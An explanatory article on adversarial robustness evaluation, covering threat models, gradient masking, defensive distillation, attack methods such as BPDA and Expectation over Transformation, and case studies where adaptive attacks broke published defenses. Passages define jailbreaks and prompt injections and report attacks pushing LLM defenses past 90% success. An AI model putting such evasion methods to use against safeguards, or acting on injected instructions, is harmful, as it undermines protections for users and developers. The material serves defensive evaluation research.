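# Choosing Intermediate Robustness Goals That Survive Adaptive Attackers

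## Robustness goals, threat models and adaptive attackers

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working as intended when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category, and large language models, which write text in reply to text. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as for help with making a weapon, but no known method makes a model refuse them under every attack. Researchers and developers therefore aim for intermediate robustness goals, which are narrower than full robustness and stated so that one can check whether a system has met them. For example, the goal might be for a classifier to keep its answer when an attacker changes every pixel slightly, or for a chatbot to resist all but a few of the attacks in a standard collection.

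Checking whether a defense is robust has proved difficult. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a history of published defenses that did well against weak attackers but later failed against stronger ones.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took pictures that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, classified correctly. For each picture x, they searched for the smallest change r such that f(x + r) = l, where f is the classifier and l is a wrong label of their choice. AlexNet labeled every picture in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after changes that a person can hardly see. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where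 pixel values run from 0 to 1. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of the altered pictures.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that such small changes matter because their effects add up across pixels. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. If the weights have average size m, the sum rises by εmn. This total can be large because a picture has many pixels, even though none changes by more than ε. Neural networks behave linearly enough for a similar attack to work on them. The attacker computes the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels, then uses its sign to shift each pixel by ε in the direction that raises the error. On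 handwritten digits, with a fairly large ε of 0.25, this single step made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

Language models have their own versions of the problem, including jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get output the model's developer meant to prevent. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on detecting misuse of Google's Gemini models, treats jailbreaks as the language-model form of adversarial examples and calls the underlying problem unsolved. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone plants in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) explains that a jailbreaking user works against the developer, usually to get content that could harm the public, whereas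 in a prompt injection an outsider works against the user, for instance to steal private data or send emails in the user's name.

People often mix up the terms, as the programmer Willison (2024) complained. Official usage does not settle the matter. NIST defines prompt injection as joining untrusted text to a more trusted party's instructions, so it also counts some attacks by the user as "direct" prompt injection. Research on defenses mostly uses the narrower sense, in which the untrusted text comes from a third party.

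Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude that jailbreaks have no natural limit comparable to the small change allowed in an image attack. This difference affects every later attempt to set a robustness goal. An image attack must stay close to the original picture. If an attacker swaps a photograph of a cat for one of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", the classifier is correct, so the attack only counts if the picture still shows a cat. But a harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever text led to it. The attacker may write a story, spread a request over several turns, or add a string of gibberish.

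*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) considers only attacks whose word sequences are likely enough, judged against a large body of ordinary writing. On safety-trained models, attacks adapted to this rule succeeded less often than unrestricted attacks that used the same amount of computing. But a real user can still try the attacks that the rule excludes.

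A successful jailbreak is also harder to define than a misclassification. A tester can detect a misclassification by comparing two labels, but deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, which testers usually leave to another language model. Rando and colleagues note that many of these judges wrongly count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing dangerous. A perfect automatic judge would solve the jailbreak problem, because a developer could block whatever it flagged. Prompt injections are easier to score, because a test can record whether the model took a forbidden action, such as sending an email.

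Some researchers think that jailbreaks should still be the easier problem, because a classifier has to label every input correctly, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers afterwards. This seems right, so even "the model never explains how to build X" is a less definite target than it sounds.

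### Threat models and what the attacker knows

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defense, because without it nobody can say what would count as breaking the defense. For example, the operator of a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and not about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The operator also has to rule out some attackers, because one who can rewrite the detector's internal parameters will always win.

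Critics also have to stay within the threat model to refute a defense's claim. If the claim is that the defense resists changes up to a certain size by one measure of distance, this excludes attacks that need a larger change, or a small change by some other measure. Such attacks may well show that the claim was not worth much, which is a separate finding and often the more important one.

An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, the numbers set by training. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Between these levels, Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words from one who sees only the finished text. A defense that holds against a white-box attacker also holds against a black-box one, but the reverse need not be true. Language models allow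 an even stronger attack, because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Retraining an image classifier this way would be pointless, since the attacker would only end up with a bad classifier, but a jailbreaker only needs the harmful answer and may not care what else the model has lost.

Security engineers assume that the attacker knows the design. The rule goes back to August Kerckhoffs, who published six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. According to *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the second was that a cipher system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. Only the key stays secret. Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". Every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and its operators should be able to replace them quickly.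 For example, an army can change a key overnight, but it can't change the design of all its cipher machines that fast.

The principle still allows some secrets in machine learning. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers qualify if the system draws new ones for every input. A fixed random quantity added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the actual outputs with the expected ones.

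Companies often depart from this by surrounding their models with filters whose details they do not publish. Rando and colleagues acknowledge that these systems protect users, but object that outsiders cannot test them rigorously. This matters even to someone who cares only about practical safety, because a test by people who did not know the design partly measures the effect of secrecy, and its result no longer holds once attackers work out the design.

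### Why failed attacks prove less than successful ones

An attacker can show that a defense fails by finding one way past it, but a defender can show that it works only by ruling out every way. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an asymmetry between attacking defenses and building them. Other kinds of security have the same asymmetry. *Security-by-Experiment* gives the example of an electronic voting system that passes its functional tests because it correctly counts every vote that arrives through the intended channel. The system may still be insecure, because somebody may be able to enter votes another way.

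Random testing is a poor way to find failures that an attacker could exploit. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% under random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, but deliberate changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero.

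Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, express the asymmetry as a pair of bounds. Let C(x) be the set of altered inputs that the threat model permits for an original x, and let d measure how far the model's output moves. What a defender wants to know is the worst case:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)), taken over all x′ in C(x).

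In most practical cases, nobody can compute the worst-case damage exactly. Any attack gives a lower bound, because the worst case is at least as bad as the damage that attack did. An upper bound requires a proof that covers all of C(x). A hundred failed attacks therefore leave the lower bound near zero and do not reduce the upper bound.

Failed attacks are some evidence that a defense is robust, but how much depends on how good the attacks were. A static evaluation uses the same fixed set of attacks whatever the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the particular defense. Carlini and colleagues give little credit to static evaluations because researchers developed the existing attacks against earlier defenses, and these attacks may well work poorly against a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness.

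The problem is worse for language models because text consists of separate symbols, so an attacker cannot adjust it gradually along a gradient as with pixels. In 2025 Schwinn and colleagues observed that automated attacks often failed even against models with no special defense, and that skilled people did better. If an attack cannot reliably break an undefended model, its failure against a defended one is poor evidence that the defense works. Nasr and colleagues therefore combined automated searches with a public competition of more than 500 participants.

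A single successful attack refutes the claim that no attack works. But many intermediate goals require only that attacks rarely work. To refute the claim that a defense meets such a goal, an attacker has to show a method whose success rate is clearly above the rate the goal allows.

### The four parts of a goal

Judging a robustness goal requires knowing what failure it should prevent, what the attacker may do, how testers measure success, and what evidence counts. The table lists these for two goals. The first comes from tests that Athalye and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small images in ten categories. The second is a low attack success rate on HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of harmful requests, as Nasr and colleagues tested it.

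| Part | Small changes to images | Jailbreak defense |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to prevent | The classifier gives a picture the wrong label | The model gives harmful content in answer to a request from the benchmark |
| What the attacker may do | Change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, with full knowledge of the model and the defense | Write any text; access ranges from outputs only to full knowledge |
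| Measure | Robust accuracy: the share of pictures still classified correctly under the strongest attack tried | Attack success rate: the share of requests for which the attack gets harmful content |
| Evidence that counts | Gradient attacks of many steps, fitted to the defense | Automated or human attacks, fitted to the defense, with a manual check of the successes |

The image goal is defined precisely. A pixel limit of 0.031 means the same in every laboratory, so when Athalye and colleagues report 47% robust accuracy for one defense, another team can try to lower that figure. The jailbreak goal is looser in almost every row. For example, HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse. Schwinn and colleagues point out that an overall score therefore mixes weakness under attack with differences in policy.

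Unlike robust accuracy, which counts only a classifier's correct answers, attack success rate doesn't measure usefulness. A chatbot that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the safeguard blocks.

The last row alone can decide the verdict. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve language-model defenses, most with attack success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had mostly reported rates near zero. The goal was still a low attack success rate, but the evidence had changed.

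### Three tests for a goal

We can examine past goals by asking whether their reported results held up after attackers adapted, whether meeting them helped outside their threat models, and whether different teams' results could be compared over time.

Only the first of these is about whether a claim was true. A defense can pass it and still be of little use, so the question about the threat model matters too. The case for narrow goals rests on an argument from Carlini and colleagues that works in only one direction. A system that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against a freer attacker, who can also make small changes. But resisting small changes is no guarantee against other attacks, and the system may fail against all of them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) went further and called the security case for the usual small-change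 rules weak. It suggested that researchers present such work as a contribution to machine learning in general, and develop more realistic threat models for security.

Rando and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson for language models. They want researchers seeking scientific understanding to work on narrow, formally defined problems, because a field that cannot solve those is unlikely to solve vaguer ones. They also report the contrary view, that the field has moved on from toy problems because it is finally dealing with real attackers. Both sides could be right about different goals, so the question has to be answered separately for each goal.

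Unless results are comparable over time, researchers can't tell whether defenses have improved or the test has changed. In image research, Athalye and colleagues warned against comparing defenses tested on different datasets, because some datasets are much easier than others. Comparison is also difficult with language models, because companies update their products without notice and the judge model may change between studies. Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original test procedure and added benchmarks of their own, but they caution against using their success rates to rank the twelve defenses.

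## Gradient masking: defenses that hide failures from the attack

A failed attack proves little partly because of gradient masking, in which a defense deprives attacks of a useful gradient but does not eliminate the harmful inputs. The term comes from *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). Masking can make a weak defense look strong because most tests of image classifiers rely on attacks that follow the gradient.

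### How a gradient attack searches, and how the search fails

The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, known as the fast gradient sign method, follows the gradient once. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps of the same kind:

x_(k+1) = Π[ x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) ]

Here L is the network's error on the correct label y, and α is the size of each step. If a pixel has changed by more than the limit, Π moves it back to the limit.

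Software computes the gradient in two passes. The forward pass runs the picture through the network's layers to get an answer. The backward pass multiplies the layers' slopes together in reverse order. If one layer has a slope of zero, the product is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

Rounding the input is enough to cause this. Suppose a toy classifier sees a single pixel with brightness x between 0 and 1. It computes the score s(x) = 10x − 3.5 and answers "cat" if the score is positive and "airplane" if it is negative. The original pixel is 0.32, so the score is −0.3 and the classifier correctly answers "airplane". The attacker may change the brightness by at most 0.05. The slope of the score is 10, so brightening the pixel raises the score. At 0.36, the score is +0.1 and the classifier answers "cat".

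Now suppose the defender rounds the pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying it. The pixel 0.32 becomes 0.3, which scores −0.5. Since 0.319 and 0.321 also round to 0.3, the slope at 0.32 is zero. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps (0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and so on), where it does not exist. The attack above therefore stays at 0.32 however many steps it takes, and the tester records a success for the defense. But 0.36 rounds to 0.4, which scores +0.5, so adding the same 0.04 still changes the classification from airplane to cat.

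With one pixel, an attacker would soon find this by trying both directions. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, each of which could go up or down, so nobody can try all the combinations.

*Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) makes the same point with a classifier that reports only its most likely class. If it used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" and now reports just "airplane", a tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output. Yet every picture that fooled the classifier before still fools it. The attacker can also train a substitute model to imitate the defended one and use the substitute's gradient, since adversarial examples made for one model often fool another. *Practical Black-Box Attacks* tested this on digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using only the labels they returned. After 800 queries to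 train the substitute, the attack fooled Amazon's classifier with 96.19% of the altered digits and Google's with 88.94%.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of masking is defensive distillation, which Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call the state of the art of its time. It changes how a network learns to use its last step, the softmax. The softmax turns a raw score for each class, called a logit, into a probability:

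F_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x)/T)

Here z_i is the logit for class i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more equal.

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues trained a network at a high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training picture. For example, a badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1". They then trained a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities, and set its temperature back to 1 for use.

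Defensive distillation looked very effective in tests by Papernot and colleagues. They attacked 100 pictures from each of two datasets, trying to make the classifier assign each picture to each of the nine wrong classes while changing at most 112 input values. At a temperature of 100, distillation reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

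Distillation made the network's gradients almost disappear. On CIFAR-10, their average size was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had become smoother, so that small changes to an image had less effect. They supported this with a derivation showing that, for fixed logits, raising the temperature T shrinks the gradient. They expected the trained network to stay less sensitive after T went back to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

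However, the logits change during training. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a network whose logits are divided by 100 during training can learn to make them about 100 times larger. They measured the average total size of the logits at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Resetting the temperature to 1 removes the division but leaves the logits large. In an ordinary network, a wrong class's logit might be 5 below the right one's, which makes its probability e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of the right class's. If the gap is 500, the ratio is about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient becomes zero for the same reason.

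Carlini and Wagner therefore divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient. This does not change which class scores highest, so a picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one. With this change and two smaller ones, the attack that distillation had stopped succeeded on 96.4% of digits, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same modified attack succeeded 86% of the time on an undistilled network. This comparison leaves little reason to think that distillation helps, though it does not show that distillation makes networks more vulnerable, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks.

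A second paper followed in August. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three new attacks, one for each of three common ways to measure the size of a change. Their main attack works with the logits directly, so saturated probabilities do not matter. It looks for a small change that also minimizes

max( max{Z(x′)_i : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)_t , −κ )

where Z(x′)_i is the logit for class i, t is the class the attacker wants, and κ sets how far t must lead the others. All three attacks succeeded on every picture they tried, with or without distillation. Distilled networks did require somewhat larger changes in most cases. On digits, for example, the average Euclidean distance from the original rose from 1.76 to 2.2 for a randomly chosen target class.

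The most informative experiment varied the temperature from 1 to 100. Against the old attack, higher temperatures had seemed to give steadily more protection, cutting its success rate on digits from 91% to about 0.5%. With the new attack, Carlini and Wagner found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found. Raising the temperature made the old attack fail more often but did not move the adversarial examples further away.

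Attackers did not need the distilled network's gradient. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks*, the fast gradient sign method failed when applied directly to distilled networks, but succeeded at every temperature tested when it used the gradient of an undistilled substitute. Carlini and Wagner also transferred examples from an ordinary network. They raised κ to 40 so that the ordinary network misclassified the examples with high confidence, and nearly all of them then fooled the distilled network too. Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work on the distilled network, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

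In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the defense's inventors, Papernot and McDaniel, acknowledged that attackers could now evade distillation and named gradient masking as a cause. They proposed a new version that trains the network to put uncertain inputs in a separate "outlier" class. To check it for masking, they attacked it both directly and through substitute models, with similar results. However, they tested it only on handwritten digits and called their evaluation preliminary.

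### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

A distilled network learns to mask its gradients during training. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term obfuscated gradients for cases where the defense's design makes masking unavoidable. They distinguish three kinds and give a way around each.

**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defense includes a step such as rounding that has no useful slope. Suppose the defense first passes the picture through a function g and then through an ordinary classifier f, and that g changes the picture only slightly, so that g(x) ≈ x. The slope of g should then be roughly that of a function that does nothing, which is 1. The attacker can use this approximation:

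∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Only the backward pass uses the stand-in. The forward pass uses the real g, so the attacker always sees the defended system's true answer. In the single-pixel example, the stand-in gives a slope of 10 instead of zero. An attacker taking steps of 0.02 moves from 0.32 to 0.34, which still rounds to 0.3, and then to 0.36, where the answer flips.

More generally, when a layer lacks a useful gradient, the attacker can replace it with a similar smooth function on the backward pass only. Athalye and colleagues call this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Using the smooth function on both passes worked much worse or not at all.

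**Stochastic gradients** come from defenses that make random changes to the picture or the network at every use. A gradient computed for one random draw may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker instead averages over many draws. If t is a random change of the kind that the defense makes, then

∇E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) · Σ ∇f(t_i(x)), summed over k random draws t_1, …, t_k

This method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), requires the attacker to know what kinds of random change the defense makes, but not which one it will make next. Athalye and colleagues used it to break defenses, including one that enlarged each picture by a random amount and added a random border. Its designers had considered an attack over a larger set of these changes computationally impossible.

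**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defense runs a long computation before classifying, such as a loop that gradually replaces the picture with a similar "clean" one. The backward pass then multiplies many slopes together. The product of a hundred slopes is about 10⁻³⁰ if each is 0.5 and about 10³⁰ if each is 2.

The attacker can get around this with a change of variables. They write the picture as x = h(z), where h is smooth and produces only pictures that the cleaning step g leaves unchanged, so g(h(z)) = h(z). They then search over z instead of pixels, using the gradient of f(h(z)), which does not involve the loop.

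### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues checked how common these problems were among defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Of the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

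| Defense | What it does | Gradient problem | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags inputs by their distances to neighboring examples | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Input transformations | Compresses, crops or rebuilds the picture | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
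| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off random parts of the network | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomly enlarges the picture and adds a border | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Replaces the picture with a more probable one nearby | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with one from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | Handwritten digits | 55% |
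| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked pictures | None found | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on pictures made to fool an earlier network | None found | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

These accuracies can't be used to rank the defenses, because the permitted changes differed and so did the datasets (ImageNet is a large collection of photographs). Attacks on six of the defenses could change each pixel by at most 0.031. The limit was 0.015 for cascade adversarial training, and for input transformations and Defense-GAN it applied to the average change across the picture. The designers of the local intrinsic dimensionality method told Athalye and colleagues that they had not meant it as a defense.

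But Athalye and colleagues kept to each paper's own threat model, so their attacks refute the original claims. PixelDefend, for example, claimed 46% accuracy, but the new attack reduced it to 9% at the same limit. One of the input transformations, a version of the rounding example, stores each pixel with fewer bits. The do-nothing stand-in was enough to defeat it.

Defense-GAN was the one defense that Athalye and colleagues broke only partially. They found pictures that its generator could produce and that fooled the classifier. These needed changes only 1.46 times as large as on an undefended classifier, so a perfect version of the defense would have had 0% accuracy. The real version does not find exactly the right picture, and this error altered the attackers' pictures enough that they no longer fooled the classifier. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. The remaining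 55% accuracy came from a flaw in the implementation, so it is poor evidence for the idea behind the defense.

Results inflated by gradient masking also made accurate results look worse by comparison. The thermometer encoding paper reported 80% accuracy when the defense was combined with adversarial training, far above the 47% for adversarial training alone. Under the new attack, the combination fell to 30%. It had been trained against the paper's own weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. The cascade adversarial training paper used a strong attack from the start and claimed only about what Athalye and colleagues later measured. Before the new attacks, anyone comparing the published figures would have ranked these defenses in the wrong order.

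### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed five results that suggest masking. Each is a result that should not occur if the attack is searching well.

1. **A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.** With full access to the network, an attacker who can take many steps should find at least as many failures as one who takes a single step. If the many-step attack does worse, it has probably got stuck.
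2. **A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, and so should never do worse. Pictures made on a different network, for example, reduced the accuracy of the adversarially trained thermometer defense to 67%, while the designers' own white-box attack left it at 80%.
3. **An attack with no limit on the change does not always succeed.** Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole picture with one of something else. Accuracy should therefore fall to zero. The designers of Defense-GAN ran an attack of this kind that succeeded less than 5% of the time on their strongest model.
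4. **Random sampling finds adversarial examples when the gradient attack does not.** If 100,000 random points include a failure that the gradient attack missed, the gradient is misleading.
5. **Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.** Every change within a small limit is also within a larger one, so more freedom cannot make the best attack worse. A much larger limit should make it clearly better.

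Designers can use these signs to catch unintended masking. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an ImageNet classifier trained on pictures from a one-step attack. The network had learned to make that attack produce weak examples instead of resisting strong ones. It misclassified 26.6% of pictures from a one-step attack that used its own gradient, but up to 36.3% of pictures made by attacking another network, which is the second warning sign. Looking for tiny gradients would have missed the problem, because the average gradient was larger than in an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10). Looking for the first sign would have missed it too, because many-step attacks still beat one-step attacks on this network.

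### Why passing the five tests proves little

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case, but many later researchers treated the list as a test that a defense could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that did this and give a counterexample to this use of the list.

They tested Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network and learns during training how much to add. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues used adversarial training on networks with and without the noise, then attacked them with ten gradient steps and five restarts. They repeated the attack on the noisy networks, averaging the gradient over several random draws to counter the noise. The table gives accuracy for one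 network design, trained on 100 ImageNet categories, with one form of the noise.

| Largest change per pixel | No noise | With noise, ordinary attack | With noise, averaged gradient (25 draws) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.44% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| 4/255 | 50.94% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

At the larger limit, the noise seemed to add almost ten points of robust accuracy but in fact reduced it by more than six. In all sixteen comparisons that Popovic and colleagues made, across two network designs and several ways of adding the noise, the noisy network did better than the plain one under the ordinary attack and worse under the averaged one. The noise did improve accuracy on unaltered pictures, but that was not the benefit its designers claimed.

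Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report for the five signs and did not describe repeating those checks on their own networks. This gap in the counterexample is probably not serious, because it is easy to see how such a defense could pass. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way on average, so the noise makes the attacker's search less efficient without stopping it. More steps and larger limits still help the attacker, and an attack with no limit can eventually succeed, so the results never contradict one another.

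On any checklist of this kind, a warning sign is good evidence that an attack has missed failures, but the absence of warning signs shows only that the attacks' results are consistent with each other, which can also happen when every attack misses failures. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged attack to the list, which would have caught noise injection, but they note that even the longer list may miss some cases.

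The problem gets worse if designers make passing the checklist their goal, because they will tend to drop or adjust defenses that show a listed sign and keep those that mask gradients in some other way. The list is more useful for finding faults in an attack before anyone trusts its results. The goal should be robust accuracy under the strongest attack that people who know the defense can build. Carlini and Wagner had already advised designers in 2016 to find out why an existing attack fails on a new defense, and whether a small modification would make it work. For defensive distillation, that would have meant noticing that the logits were about a hundred times too large and dividing them by a hundred.

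## Why defenses still failed once authors tested them adaptively

Carlini and Wagner in effect asked designers to build adaptive attacks on their own defenses. By 2020 most designers did so, but outsiders still broke the defenses. An adaptive attack, like a fixed one, can fail against a weak defense if the attack is badly built.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 many researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers. Three used a neural network trained to tell altered pictures from natural ones. Three looked for unusual statistical patterns using principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two ran other statistical tests. Of the last two, one blurred the picture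 and the other switched off random parts of the network, on the theory that this would change a wrong answer.

Some of these methods relied only on a quirk of the data. In MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, pixels near the border are almost always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks change them slightly. One detector relied on this difference, which an attacker can remove by leaving the border pixels unchanged. Carlini and Wagner found no such difference on CIFAR-10.

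Other detectors worked well as long as the attacker ignored them. One detector network caught 98% of altered digits. But a detector network has a gradient too, so an attacker who knows about it can include it in the search. Carlini and Wagner took the classifier's logits Z_i(x) for its N classes and the detector's score D(x), which is positive when the detector objects, and combined them into one classifier with N + 1 classes:

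G_i(x) = Z_i(x), for i ≤ N

G_(N+1)(x) = (D(x) + 1) · max_j Z_j(x)

If the highest logit is 8 and D is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, so G labels the picture adversarial. If D is −0.25 instead, the extra class scores only 6 and G outputs the ordinary class with the highest logit. Any picture that G puts in a wrong ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker can find one with the same attack that works on an undefended network. On the digits, this attack succeeded every time, and the average change had a Euclidean size of 2.31, compared with 2.05 without the detector.

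The hardest method to beat ran the network 30 times with different random parts switched off and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. When attacked with the same kind of combined function, it still caught 60% of the altered pictures. A designer could have stopped there and reported that the defense had survived an adaptive test. Carlini and Wagner looked for the cause and found that the detector measured disagreement in probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, so the search could not balance this measure against the size of the change. They then used logits to search for pictures that fooled many fixed random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, this required changes about five times as large as before, though still invisible. They called this defense the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

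### The 2019 guidance

Carlini and colleagues turned errors like these into a checklist for designers. The table gives its main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Error it guards against |
|---|---|
| Attack the whole defense, with an objective written for it | Relying on attacks that researchers tuned to older defenses |
| Report accuracy on unaltered inputs and, for a detector, how detections trade off against false alarms | Praising a system that fails on too many ordinary inputs |
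| Check that doubling the number of steps does not help the attack | Stopping the attack too early |
| Include attacks that do not use the gradient | Mistaking masked gradients for robustness |
| Use attacks that differ in kind | Counting near-copies of one attack as separate evidence |
| Test with attacks that the designer did not use in training | Crediting a defense that has learned to resist only one attack |
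| Average over any randomness in the defense | Mistaking a noisy search for a robust system |
| Compare attacks picture by picture | Understating what several attacks achieve together |
| Try the attack on an undefended or known-broken model | Trusting an attack that has a bug |
| Release the code and the trained model | Leaving outsiders unable to find mistakes |

The advice to compare picture by picture matters because different attacks can succeed on different pictures. If one attack fools a classifier on half the pictures and a second fools it on the other half, each leaves 50% accuracy, but an attacker who tries both reduces it to zero. The advice on code comes from experience, since Carlini and Wagner could not get the designers' code for seven of the ten detectors and had to write their own. In the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defenses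 as testing them.

Neither the checklist nor the five warning signs of masking can show for certain whether a defense works. The checklist's first item is a warning not to follow it mindlessly, and Carlini and colleagues noted that some of the strongest defenses do not satisfy every item. They also discouraged designers from citing the 2017 study to justify tests against attackers who do not know about the defense. Carlini and Wagner had included that case only to show how weak some detectors were.

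### Thirteen defenses that outsiders broke

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Nearly all of the papers proposing them included adaptive tests, though at least three had no explicit one. In the 2017 study almost none had included such tests, and in the 2018 study about a third had. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defenses. The designers of twelve confirmed the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

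They chose the defenses to illustrate different ideas, so we can't infer from their result what share of all published defenses would fail. But they reported on every defense they selected. Three of the cases show how a sincere adaptive test can go wrong.

**k-Winners-Take-All** keeps only the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can change which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient is useless to an attacker, as the designers intended. They tested the defense with gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited to 8/255 per pixel, they reported 50.0% accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training.

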